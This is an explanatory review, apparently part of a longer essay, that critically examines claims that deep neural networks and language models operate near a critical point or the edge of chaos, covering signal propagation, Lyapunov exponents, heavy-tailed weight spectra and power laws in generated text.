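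Simulations confirmed that very deep networks of this kind do not train with common initializations. With full-strength residual connections, however, networks with batch or layer normalization are critical for any initialization. The gradient explosion also shrinks quickly during training, and gradients have a much smaller range after a single step.

### Avalanches in ResNets

Ghavasieh and colleagues looked for direct signs of criticality in three untrained ResNets, with 18, 50 and 152 layers. Counting every operation as a layer gave depths of 60, 158 and 464. Signal strength varies greatly between operations, so they gave each layer its own avalanche threshold instead of the single one used for the plain networks. They set each threshold at the layer's average signal strength plus zero to three standard deviations.

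Across a million inputs per network, avalanche sizes and durations approximately followed power laws. The crackling-noise relation gave a growth exponent of about 2 at every threshold, as in a critical branching process. However, the power laws were weaker than in the plain networks, and the largest avalanches departed from them. Residual connections also offer a simpler explanation for long avalanches. They copy an unusually strong signal between layers, so it can stay above the threshold for many layers without a phase transition.

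In the newest version of the paper, Ghavasieh and colleagues also varied a control parameter, the trainable scale by which batch normalization multiplies each signal in its last step. This scale normally starts at 1. They measured signal strength relative to its typical fluctuations in 500 random networks at each value of the scale, and found a sharp change close to 1. Davis and Frank (2022) had found that ResNets train poorly with initial scales above 1 or below about 0.05, and can train well between about 0.1 and 1, so the sharp change is near the upper end of the good range.

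This evidence is suggestive but falls short of the standard set by the magnet. Ghavasieh and colleagues located the transition by measurement rather than deriving it in advance. The three ResNets have different designs, so comparing them is not finite-size scaling. The networks also train well at scales down to a tenth of the transition value, which suggests an upper limit on branch strength more than an advantage to being at the critical point.

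There is a lower limit too. Bachlechner and colleagues tested ResNets whose branches started with a batch-normalization scale of zero. Although these networks began close to the identity, as ReZero networks do, the 56-layer version took 39 epochs to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 20 for the ordinary one.

### Attention adds a second way to fail

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of activations. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on how well its "query" matches their "keys". Fully connected layers then act on each token separately. Both kinds of layer have residual connections and normalization.

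With attention, the relevant comparison is between tokens in one input rather than between two inputs. In an untrained transformer with small query and key weights, the attention weights are nearly equal, so every token receives almost the same average. The squared length of a token's vector and its dot product with any other token's vector therefore rise by the same amount, which increases the cosine similarity between tokens (1 means they point the same way). In a long sequence with layer normalization, an attention variance of 1 and no fully connected layers, a cosine similarity that starts at 0.2 rises to 0.76 after five attention layers and to 0.91 after twelve.

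In rank collapse, the representations of different tokens become more alike with depth until they are identical. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed that this stops the queries and keys from learning, because their gradients vanish. When all tokens are identical, changing the attention weights doesn't change the weighted average. Noci and colleagues prevented the collapse by weakening the residual branches as depth increases. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies sequence length as a further cause. Longer sequences make the outputs of a single attention layer more alike, which speeds up the collapse with depth.

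Dropout also prevents rank collapse, according to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024). It switches off different units for different tokens, which keeps creating differences between them, so their similarity settles below 1. The same effect limits the depth of plain networks.

The opposite failure comes from query and key weights that are too large. Attention turns matching scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Two tokens with scores of 0.1 and 0 receive 52% and 48% of the weight, but with scores of 10 and 0 the first receives 99.995%. Giorlandino and Goldt call this concentration entropy collapse in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2025). The signal still propagates, but training becomes unstable. Their theory uses the variance of the queries and keys as the control parameter and gives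 the residual strength needed to keep the tokens distinct when that variance is low. They also provide an algorithm that maps which initial settings are trainable.

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, found a full transition between order and chaos in transformers with tanh fully connected layers. They varied the variances of the weights and the strengths of the attention and fully connected branches. In the ordered phase all token vectors collapse onto one line, and in the chaotic phase they spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Without fully connected layers, the token vectors only collapse.

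Cowsik and colleagues found that transformers, unlike plain networks, have separate boundaries for signals and gradients, so they have four phases instead of two. One Lyapunov exponent measures distance from the boundary between collapse and spreading, and another measures how quickly gradients grow or shrink.

The two exponents, calculated before training, predicted the test loss (the error on new data) at the end of training, and the loss was lowest where both were zero. This is a stronger result than a limit on trainable depth, because it concerns how well the finished network performs. Neither exponent was enough alone, so a transformer at the edge of chaos for its tokens can still be badly initialized.

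### Taking normalization away

Some recent transformers replace layer normalization with a simple curve, tanh or the similar function erf, applied to each activation. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, extended the calculation of Doshi and colleagues to attention and asked what this change does. With layer normalization before each branch, gradients grow as a power of depth. With the curve instead, they grow roughly as an exponential of the square root of depth, as in a tanh residual network. (Alekseev calls this regime subcritical even though the gradients grow.)

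The predictions held in untrained image transformers with 128 blocks, each made of one attention layer and one fully connected part. On CIFAR-100 images, predicted and measured gradient growth in the middle and deep blocks typically differed by a factor of less than 1.25. The predictions were least accurate when the attention weights were large. In training, the networks with erf were more sensitive to depth and initial weights than those with layer normalization. A less steep erf curve, which should amplify gradients less according to the theory, allowed stable training over a wider range of depths and learning rates.

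### Unnecessary, or already built in?

One reading of these results is that modern design has made the theory unnecessary. Designers introduced residual connections in 2015 and layer normalization in 2016, before anyone had a mean-field theory of either. A network with both has no critical weight variance, so nobody needs to look for one.

The other reading, that these components satisfy the theory's condition automatically, explains the interventions better. When researchers weaken the residual connections, use batch normalization without them or replace layer normalization with a curve, gradients grow quickly again or the network becomes harder to train, much as the calculation predicts. The theory has also guided new designs. Bachlechner and colleagues based theirs on dynamical isometry, and *Transformers Get Stable* presents an initialization and scaling scheme that keeps the size of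 signals and gradients constant and can be used to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

The second reading does not make initialization irrelevant. Doshi and colleagues found that fully connected networks with residual connections and normalization train from almost any initialization, but Cowsik and colleagues found that the final test loss of transformers depends on initialization. These results are compatible because the first is about whether a network trains and the second is about how well it performs after training, and because attention can fail in ways that fully connected layers cannot.

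However, residual connections, normalization and attention satisfy a weaker condition than criticality in the physicist's sense. Doshi and colleagues call a network critical if its gradients stay finite or follow a power law with depth. When this holds for every weight variance, no control parameter separates two phases, and no value of the variance is special.

Real transformers are also shallow for a theory about infinite depth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that they have between 6 and about 100 layers, so a Lyapunov exponent can describe growth only over that many layers. A factor of 1.05 per layer multiplies a squared gradient by only about 130 over 100 layers. Farid describes weaker residual branches and normalization inside them as ways of choosing a small step size, so that each layer changes the signal only a little. This account needs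 no phase transition to explain why these networks train, and at these depths it predicts much the same thing as the criticality hypothesis.

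## Are trained networks near a critical point?

Claim 2, that trained networks are near the edge of chaos regardless of their initialization, needs its own evidence. Mean-field theory calculates where that edge is for random weights, but gradient descent makes the weights depend on one another and on the data.

Even a small change of this kind can matter. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random weights, each with variance 1/1,000, stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 2. Adding a second matrix that stretches one direction by 5 and sends every direction perpendicular to it to zero raises the variance of the weights by only 2.5%, but it raises the largest stretching factor from about 2 to 5.2. If the training data use that direction, a formula based on the weight variance will incorrectly predict what happens to their signals.

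The one exception is an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling of weights. Under this scaling, each weight in a wider network has to move less to fit the same data, and at infinite width the hidden layers process signals after training just as they did before. Networks of practical width can be far from this limit, so researchers have to measure trained networks directly.

### Eighty image classifiers

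Vock and Meisel (2025) made the largest such measurement in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, analysing 80 networks from TorchVision, a public library of image models. Each had been trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of about 1.3 million labelled images, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The networks belong to 21 families of architecture, including ResNets and vision transformers, and span about a decade of progress since 2012.

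Vock and Meisel used two measures of distance from criticality. The first imitates the branching parameter. They averaged the absolute activity of the units in the input layer and in the output layer, and defined

σ = output activity / input activity.

They took σ = 1 as critical, so the distance is Σ = |1 − σ|. The second measure is a Lyapunov exponent. It uses Λ₀, the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian, which is the factor by which the network stretches a small change to the image in its most sensitive direction. The exponent is

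λ₀ = ln Λ₀ / depth,

where depth is the number of modules, the components from which the code builds the network. The critical value is zero.

Newer networks were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between year and accuracy. Both distances from criticality fell by more than a factor of ten over the period, although their correlations with year were weaker, at −0.37 for Σ and −0.46 for λ₀. More accurate networks also had smaller values of both. Vock and Meisel concluded that a decade of progress had implicitly driven successful networks towards criticality. However, λ₀ was positive in all 80 networks, so by this measure every one was still supercritical.

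Newer networks also tend to be larger, and size could explain their accuracy. Vock and Meisel therefore fitted 15 regression models, one for every combination of four predictors: Σ, λ₀, the number of parameters and the number of modules. Each model included a separate baseline accuracy for every architecture family.

| Predictors | Variation in accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| Parameters, modules or both | 7–20% |
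| Σ, λ₀ or both | 32–50% |
| All four | more than 60% |
| Predictors together with the architecture family | more than 87% |

The model with all four predictors did best on standard criteria that penalize extra predictors, so the two distances contain information about accuracy that size does not. The last row shows that much of the variation lies between architecture families, which differ in many ways besides the four predictors.

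Vock and Meisel's third comparison is the best designed of the three, because the two networks in each pair have the same architecture. It uses the two sets of weights that TorchVision offers for many networks, one that reproduces the original results and one from an improved training recipe introduced in October 2021. The new recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points, while Σ fell by a median of 0.10 and Λ₀ by 0.27. But the effect on sensitivity was very uneven. The change in Λ₀ had an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the networks) of 17.7, more than sixty times the size of the median change.

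### Closer to a transition, or only less sensitive?

A fall in λ₀ means that the most damaging small change to an image has less effect on the output. We would expect better classifiers to have this property, since a network that ignores irrelevant details should generalize better. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) cites earlier research that relates the size of the Jacobian to generalization, and this relation doesn't require a phase transition.

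The two explanations differ on what happens when λ₀ is negative. If criticality is what helps, accuracy should be highest at λ₀ = 0 and fall on either side. If low sensitivity helps, accuracy must still peak somewhere, because a network that ignores its input is useless, but there is no reason for the peak to be at zero. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no network with a negative λ₀. Vock and Meisel pushed smaller networks to either side of zero with an extra term in the training loss, but their results are evidence about performance, not about the λ₀ that ordinary training produces.

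It is also unclear whether zero is a special value for these measures. In mean-field theory, χ₁ compares the same quantity in successive layers, and a factor of 1 is special because a network can repeat it through any number of layers. Λ₀ and σ compare pixels with class scores, which have different units. Doubling every number in a network's last layer doubles both σ and Λ₀ but changes no classifications, because the highest score is still the highest. Supplying pixel values from 0 to 255 rather than from 0 to 1, and shrinking the first layer's weights to compensate, divides Λ₀ by 255 and also changes no classifications. Comparisons between networks can still be valid if all of them use the same units, but whether a network counts as supercritical depends partly on convention.

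This could also affect the comparison of training recipes. Recipes of that period commonly used label smoothing, which discourages extreme scores and could lower σ and Λ₀ simply by shrinking the output.

Panahi and colleagues studied a case that can be solved exactly. The inputs come from two classes, each normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and the class centres are 4 apart. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the ideal score is 4 times the distance from the boundary between the classes, so a small change in the input becomes 4 times larger everywhere. If the score is converted to a probability, the factor is exactly 1 on the boundary and about 0.001 at each class centre. The same classifier is therefore supercritical when measured at its scores, but when measured at its probabilities it is critical on the boundary and strongly subcritical at the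 centres.

Dividing by depth causes another problem. If a network stretches its most sensitive direction 100-fold, λ₀ is 0.46 with 10 modules and 0.023 with 200. The deeper network seems twenty times closer to criticality, although its output is equally sensitive. Networks got deeper over the decade, so λ₀ could have fallen even if sensitivity had not changed.

Even random networks exactly at the edge of chaos would show such a trend, because χ₁ = 1 fixes the average squared singular value, while λ₀ depends on the largest singular value. In wide linear networks with Gaussian weights where that average is exactly 1, λ₀ is 0.69 with one layer, 0.17 with ten and 0.028 with a hundred. A network with a positive λ₀ may therefore not be in the chaotic phase, and λ₀ can shrink without networks approaching the edge.

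Vock and Meisel anticipated part of this objection. They found that Λ₀, without the division by depth, also predicted accuracy. Their regressions included the number of modules, and their comparison of recipes kept depth constant. These controls make it unlikely that the whole trend comes from depth, but they support the claim that better networks are less sensitive, which both explanations predict.

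The other measure, σ, is not corrected for depth, although a branching parameter describes a single step. If each of 100 layers multiplied activity by 1.05, σ would be about 130, and if each multiplied it by 0.95, σ would be about 0.006. The corresponding distances Σ would be about 130 and 0.99, although the two networks are almost equally far from a factor of 1 per layer. Also, σ concerns the amount of activity while λ₀ concerns differences between inputs, so they relate to different boundaries, which need not coincide.

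Vock and Meisel tested the effect of size only in untrained networks. They built tanh networks with 1,000 layers of 25 to 1,600 units and multiplied all the weights by a common factor. The critical weight size fell as the number of neurons N grew, with a fitted exponent of −0.545. Mean-field theory gives −1/2 because the weight variance has to shrink as 1/N, so the shift mostly comes from summing more inputs. For the 80 trained networks, they measured no critical exponents and did not test whether any change sharpens with network size. Ghavasieh and colleagues similarly object that most evidence for criticality in deep networks rests on summary measures such as Lyapunov exponents instead of avalanche statistics.

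### Sensitivity along class boundaries

The survey gives each network one exponent, but a trained network can be far more sensitive to some inputs than to others. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) calculated the exponent separately at each input. They trained fully connected tanh networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, with at least 98% accuracy. In narrow, deep networks, the exponents formed a ridge of large positive values along the circle, and the direction of greatest stretching ran across it. This makes sense for a classifier, which has to give the same answer for points on the same side of the circle and different answers for points on opposite sides, however close they are.

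On the ridge, the exponent multiplied by the number of layers stopped growing as the networks got deeper. Storm and colleagues explain that the network only has to turn the typical gap between neighbouring points of opposite classes into an output difference of about 1. If that gap is 0.01, the network has to stretch it about 100-fold, whether it has ten layers or a hundred. The exponent per layer therefore falls in inverse proportion to depth, so the task can produce a trend towards zero without any transition.

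A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, trained on MNIST, showed a similar pattern. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters, and images with larger exponents had higher error rates. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also found that the ridges coincide with decision boundaries in networks with continuous depth. However, in the networks that Storm and colleagues trained on the circle, the ridges faded as the layers got wider. Panahi and colleagues proved that in their two-class problem the scores have a ridge on the boundary if the network minimizes squared error, as Storm's networks did, but not if it minimizes cross-entropy.

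One of Storm and colleagues' results supports claim 2. They initialized networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units at weight variances below, at and above the critical value. In all three cases, training moved the distribution of exponents until it was centred near zero. They call this a self-organizing effect. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to showing that training leads to the boundary from both sides.

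Their explanation, though, does not require a critical state. The network needs positive exponents near the boundary between classes and negative exponents inside each class, so the distribution ends up around zero. An average of zero over regions that stretch and regions that shrink is different from the edge of chaos in a wide random network, where the factor per layer is 1 for every input. The explanation also does not require stretching and shrinking to balance exactly in other tasks.

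### Language models during training

Farid found that the exponents moved away from zero during training in two small language models from Pythia, a family of open models with published weights from many stages of training. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest factor by which the layer stretches a small change in the token vectors, and subtracted the effect of growth in the vectors' length. Farid also measured the largest stretching factor of the whole network. The values are averages over eight prompts of 16 tokens, and the last row is calculated from the row above it.

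| | 6-layer model, before → after training | 12-layer model, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Total stretching by the whole network | about 200-fold → 1,000-fold | about 200-fold → 1,000-fold |

After training, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about tenfold, up from about twofold before. The sensitivity of the whole network changed much less, because the direction that one layer stretched most increasingly differed from the one that the next layer stretched most. Individual layers were still becoming more sensitive at the end of training, while in the smaller model the exponent of the whole network had settled within the first 3% of training.

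These results do not fit the idea that training brings a network to λ₀ = 0. The two models stretch perturbations by about the same total amount, but dividing by depth makes the exponent per layer half as large in the deeper one, which would make it seem twice as close to criticality. The evidence is limited to two small models and short prompts. The exponent of the whole network also includes any growth in the length of the token vectors, so part of its rise may come from longer vectors rather than greater sensitivity.

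### A critical point that moves

A network could also start at the critical point and leave it during training. In a student project for a statistical physics course at MIT, Jayaraman (2026, *Edge-of-chaos scaling survives training in tanh networks*) tested this by repeating the mean-field measurements after training. Jayaraman trained networks with ten hidden layers of 192 units on 6,000 MNIST images, starting from many weight scales σw (the square root of the weight variance), then followed a small perturbation through the layers to estimate the depth scale ξ.

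Before training, ξ was largest at a weight scale of 1.128, where mean-field theory places the edge of chaos for these biases. The peak moved to an initial weight scale of about 1.32 after one epoch and about 1.35 after two, and stayed there until the end of the fifth epoch, when test accuracy was 90%. Networks that began at the critical point were therefore on the ordered side after one epoch, and those that ended at the boundary had started in the chaotic phase. Jayaraman suggests that the weights shrank in the directions that matter for the data, or that the signals moved into the flat parts of tanh, either of which would lower χ₁.

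After training, these networks' distance from the boundary still depended on where they began, whereas claim 2 predicts that they would all end up near it. This disagrees with Storm and colleagues, whose networks ended up centred on zero from three starting points, though the tasks and measurements differed. The direction of the shift is also unsettled, since Vock and Meisel found that ordinary training left their small MNIST networks on the supercritical side.

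The project's title claims more than its measurements support. In random networks of four widths, Jayaraman found that ξ grows as the inverse of the distance from χ₁ = 1, with a fitted exponent of 1.03 ± 0.04. An exponent of about 1 follows from the formula ξ = 1/|ln χ₁|, and separate fits on the two sides gave 1.15 and 0.85. The trained networks had only one width, so the project has no evidence that their transition sharpens with size. Ten layers are also too few to measure a much longer depth scale. The shift in the peak is more reliable, because it depends on where differences stop shrinking and start growing.

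Jayaraman links the survival of the peak to the theory of very wide networks, in which training barely changes the hidden layers. But if that theory applied fully, the peak would not have moved. The shift shows that training changed how the hidden layers transform signals, even in a small network that learned a simple task within a few epochs.

### Critical subspaces

Ghavasieh and colleagues, who looked for avalanches in untrained networks, do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality. They argue that a system at a critical point has no typical scale, whereas tasks introduce characteristic scales. For example, the gap in the data between neighbouring points of opposite classes determines how strongly a classifier must stretch its inputs. They nonetheless cite Vock and Meisel's survey as a sign that architectures have converged towards criticality, although the survey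 covers only networks that had finished training.

One proposal is to look for a critical subspace, meaning a small part of the network's activity that is critical while the rest is not. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Low-dimensional Criticality Embedded in High-dimensional Awake Brain Dynamics* (2024), Fontenele, Sooter and colleagues recorded many neurons at once in awake mice. They split the activity into principal components, which are patterns of joint activity ordered by how much of the variation each explains. In one recording with 208 components, the first five alone produced avalanches whose sizes and durations followed power laws, and the other 203 produced no such avalanches.

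The critical part was visible only when the researchers grouped spikes into time bins longer than about 10 milliseconds, which may explain why earlier studies of awake animals disagreed. The remaining activity was largely unsynchronized. Fontenele and colleagues suggest that this unsynchronized activity may be better for telling inputs apart, so that the brain can use two regimes at once.

This is appealing for artificial networks because it would let a network fit a task that has its own scale and still carry some information without loss. But the evidence comes from brains, and the familiar objection that a shared external input can imitate criticality applies to the subspace too. The first principal components capture what neurons do together, so they would also capture the effects of such an input.

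In an artificial network, such a subspace may be too easy to find. The singular values of a deep network's Jacobian usually range from well above 1 to well below it, so some directions will have a factor close to 1 without any tuning. A fair test would fix the rule for choosing the subspace in advance, for example by taking the few components that explain most of the variation in activity, then train networks of several widths on the same task and check whether the fluctuations in that subspace grow with width as they should at a critical point.

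## Do power laws in weights, activity and generated text show criticality?

Much of the evidence for criticality in trained networks consists of power laws reported in their weights, their activity and the text that language models generate. Critical points produce power laws, but so do simpler processes, as became clear in the dispute over avalanches in brains.

### Zipf's law from a hidden variable

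In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first. This pattern, Zipf's law, also appears in the joint states of some biological systems, such as which neurons in a group are firing. In *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, Mora and Bialek call Zipf's law "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality".

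They define the energy of a state as minus the logarithm of its probability. Under Zipf's law, the energy of the state at rank r is then the logarithm of r plus a constant. Since r states have that energy or less, the logarithm of the number of states (the entropy) increases linearly with the energy, with a slope of one. In a large physical system, this linear relation means that the specific heat, the energy needed to raise the temperature by one degree, is infinite, as it is for the two-dimensional magnet at its critical temperature.

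*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) showed that the same relation arises without any critical point. In a simple example, 100 units are each on or off and do not influence one another. They share a hidden variable, such as the brightness of a scene, which changes between observations and sets the probability that each unit is on. If, for simplicity, that probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every count of active units from 0 to 100 has the same chance, 1 in 101. The patterns with a given count share that chance equally. Only one pattern has all the units on, but 100 patterns have exactly one unit off, so each of those is a hundred times rarer than the pattern with all units on.

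| Units that break an all-on or all-off pattern | Number of patterns | Rank of the last one | Probability of each | Rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 101 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 200 | 202 | 1 in 10,100 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 10,102 | 1 in 499,950 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 323,400 | 333,502 | 1 in 16,331,700 | 0.020 |

Under Zipf's law, rank times probability is constant. Schwab and colleagues proved that large systems follow this law whenever the hidden variable varies widely enough, whatever its distribution. With 100 units and a normally distributed hidden variable, the law held almost perfectly for standard deviations from 1 to 100 and failed at 0.1. It also held in a simulation where the units influenced one another at random, with a fitted slope of −1.01.

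Schwab and colleagues then checked the idea on a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly. Its spike patterns over 40 milliseconds came close to Zipf's law, and so did those of a simulated neuron. The simulated neuron fired at random, at a rate set by the same moving stimulus, with a short rest after each spike. The researchers suggest that reducing the range of the stimulus and seeing whether the law disappears could separate the explanations in other systems.

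*On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) argues that Zipf's law can also arise because researchers choose to record the variables that reveal the most variety. The hidden-variable explanation is more worrying for artificial networks, because every hidden unit responds to the same input and inputs vary greatly across a dataset. We should therefore expect something like Zipf's law in a network's activity whether or not the network is critical.

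### Heavy tails in trained weights

The squared singular values of a wide random weight matrix lie in a limited band. Training often makes some of them far larger, and the number near a large value λ then falls roughly as λ^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that heavy tails are a sign of good training. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they compared them to self-organized criticality, in which a system reaches a critical point without anyone tuning it. Their evidence was that they could produce heavy tails by changing the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. This fits the comparison badly, because choosing the batch size is a form of tuning.

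*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) tested whether the exponent predicts accuracy. The researchers fitted α to each layer of hundreds of published networks, multiplied it by the logarithm of the layer's largest squared singular value, and averaged over layers. Image classifiers with smaller averages tended to be more accurate. For each series of related networks, the table compares how much of the variation in test error this weighted exponent explains with how much the largest squared singular value explains without a power-law fit.

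| Series | Networks | Weighted exponent | Largest value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 92% | 98% |
| ResNet | 5 | 96% | 90% |
| ResNet, larger set | 19 | 89% | 74% |
| DenseNet | 4 | 98% | 99% |

The power law helps in the ResNets but adds nothing in VGG and DenseNet. Three of the series have six networks or fewer. Martin and colleagues also report that the plain average of α, the part of the measure related to criticality, predicts trends within a series less well. They advise caution when comparing different architectures.

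The weighted exponent also ranked two language models in the wrong order. GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT on a poor dataset and GPT2-small on a better one. The average weighted exponent was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small. Martin and colleagues explain that poor training had made some of GPT's weight matrices abnormally small, and that the unweighted exponents do show its defects. This explanation is reasonable, but someone who did not already know which model was better would have to guess whether to trust the weighted or unweighted exponents.

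In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) later wrote that α = 2 appears to be a critical exponent that marks a phase boundary between generalization and overfitting. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, supports this with the renormalization group, a physics method for finding how a system changes when viewed at larger and larger scales.

The sum of the squared singular values between λ and 2λ is proportional to λ to the power 2 − α, so at α = 2 every doubling of λ contributes the same amount. At α = 3 each doubling contributes half as much as the one before. At α = 1.5 it contributes 1.4 times as much, so a few very large values make up most of the total. Martin argues that a layer where this happens depends too much on a few directions and overfits.

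The value 2 is therefore special for any power law of this kind, whatever produced it. The argument that it is a critical point for learning depends on the claim that networks generalize best there, which Martin acknowledges is empirical. Researchers also measure the exponent after training, and nobody has shown that changing a control parameter takes a network through a transition at α = 2 that sharpens with size.

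Other explanations for the tails don't require a phase transition. Martin and colleagues themselves listed multiplicative noise in training as a possible cause. Repeatedly multiplying a quantity by random factors gives its distribution a power-law tail if something keeps the quantity from shrinking to zero.

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical explanation of why the tails might track quality. It starts from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian score for how well a model explains its data, and shows that this score can be calculated from the last layer's weights alone if the network fits its training data exactly. With its one free constant set to the best value, the score depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the squared singular values, which measures how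 unequal they are. The score tracked quality well in image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models.

The calculation of how heavy the tail should be uses a family of random matrices whose spectra have heavy tails even when the individual weights do not. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) studies models of this kind. The calculation gives an optimal heaviness, and the score gets worse on either side of it. This optimum lies on a smooth curve and does not involve phases.

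In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, within the range of 2 to 6 that Martin and Mahoney's theory associates with good training. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's weights from before training or with new random weights.

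Many networks kept their accuracy when a middle layer was reset to its starting weights, although that layer's α moved far outside the range. Other networks lost most of their accuracy when a layer was given new random weights, but that layer's α stayed around 5. Mason-Williams and colleagues found similar problems in larger image and language models, and found that power laws often fit the spectra poorly.

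They also point out that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't change the output. This rescaling doesn't change α either, but it can change each layer's largest singular value, and therefore its weighted exponent, by any amount.

The experiments show that a good exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network, which is a serious problem for the idea that networks learn best at α = 2 because they are critical there. But the conclusion that these measures are unrelated to performance is too strong. Ordinary training never swaps out a layer, and a measure can track quality among normally trained networks without causing it.

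### 1/f noise in a recurrent network

The power of 1/f noise is inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. White noise has equal power at every frequency. Self-organized criticality was proposed in 1987 to explain 1/f noise, which also appears in recordings of the human brain.

Chong and Feng looked for 1/f noise in LSTMs in *Self-Organization Towards 1/f Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2023; published in *Chaos* in 2024). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward. Adjustable gates control how long each unit retains information. When the networks read film reviews, their activity had a 1/f pattern that the inputs lacked. In networks larger than the task needed, the activity drifted towards white noise.

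The result rules out one simple explanation, that the units copied the pattern from the text, but the pattern could still come from a mix of memory times. Suppose some units forget within one word, others within ten, and others within a hundred or a thousand. Each group contributes fluctuations about as slow as its own memory, and the sum is close to 1/f when memory times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Training on text could easily spread the gates' memory times like this, because text has structure at the level of phrases, sentences and paragraphs.

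The drift to white noise also counts against a critical point, though not decisively. Critical fluctuations should extend over a wider range as a system grows, but here the pattern weakened. Adding units might also have moved the network away from its critical point, but showing that would require identifying the control parameter.

### Text at different sampling temperatures

A language model assigns a score to every possible next token. To choose one, the program divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature, takes the exponential of each result and picks a token with probability proportional to it. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 99% and 1% at 0.5, and 75% and 25% at 2. The text tends to be repetitive at low temperatures and nonsensical at high ones.

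The same formula governs the Ising magnet, which raises the question of whether there is a phase transition between repetitive text and nonsense. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) found one in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They generated at least 10,000 texts at each temperature with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and replaced each word with its part of speech. They then measured how much a proper noun at one position raises the chance of another at a later position.

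In sequences of 1,024 words and other tagged items, this correlation fell to a constant above zero at a temperature of 0.4. At 1 it followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.2, and at 1.6 it fell faster. Nakaishi and colleagues also summed the correlations over the whole sequence. The sum grew in proportion to the length of the text at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures. This is a proper size test, with the length of the text as the size.

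The transition appeared after about 128 of the 143,000 training steps. It also appeared in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language is critical, because the models match it best near the transition. The models did predict real text best at a temperature of 1, but training optimizes prediction at exactly that temperature, so a well-trained model should do best there with or without a transition. Nakaishi and colleagues located the transition separately, and it also lies near 1 in models of different sizes and languages, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

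The power law itself is less convincing. With an exponent of 0.2, the correlation falls only 2.5-fold when the distance grows a hundredfold, which is hard to distinguish from a constant plus a faster decay. A hidden variable, such as the type of text, could produce the constant. If some texts are news stories full of names and others are instructions with none, one proper noun makes another more likely at any distance. As the sampling temperature rises, texts would gradually lose their subject, and over a limited length this change could look like a phase transition.

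In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) tested how temperature affects an artificial language. Each text has 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. One symbol at the top of a tree produces two below it, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten levels, a little like a topic that divides into subtopics and sentences. The exact probability of each next token can be calculated, so no neural network is involved. They changed the temperature in the usual way and measured how much information the last token carries about earlier ones.

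This information followed a power law in distance at every temperature they tested. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and the information never became constant or decayed exponentially. The power law comes from the shape of the tree. Suppose that each step along a branch multiplies the correlation by 0.8. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds about two steps, one up and one down, so it multiplies the correlation by 0.64. A quantity that falls by the same factor with every doubling of distance follows a power law. Here the exponent is 0.64 for the correlation and 1.29 for the information, which is proportional to the correlation squared. Temperature changes the factor, and therefore the exponent, but the decay still follows a power law.

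The evidence is weaker at high temperatures, where the information soon sank below the noise, leaving as few as three levels of the tree to fit. The study still shows that a power law in text does not imply a critical temperature, but it does not explain the constant correlations that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperature. One likely reason is that the tree cannot fall into a repetition loop, whereas a language model copies from what it has already written.

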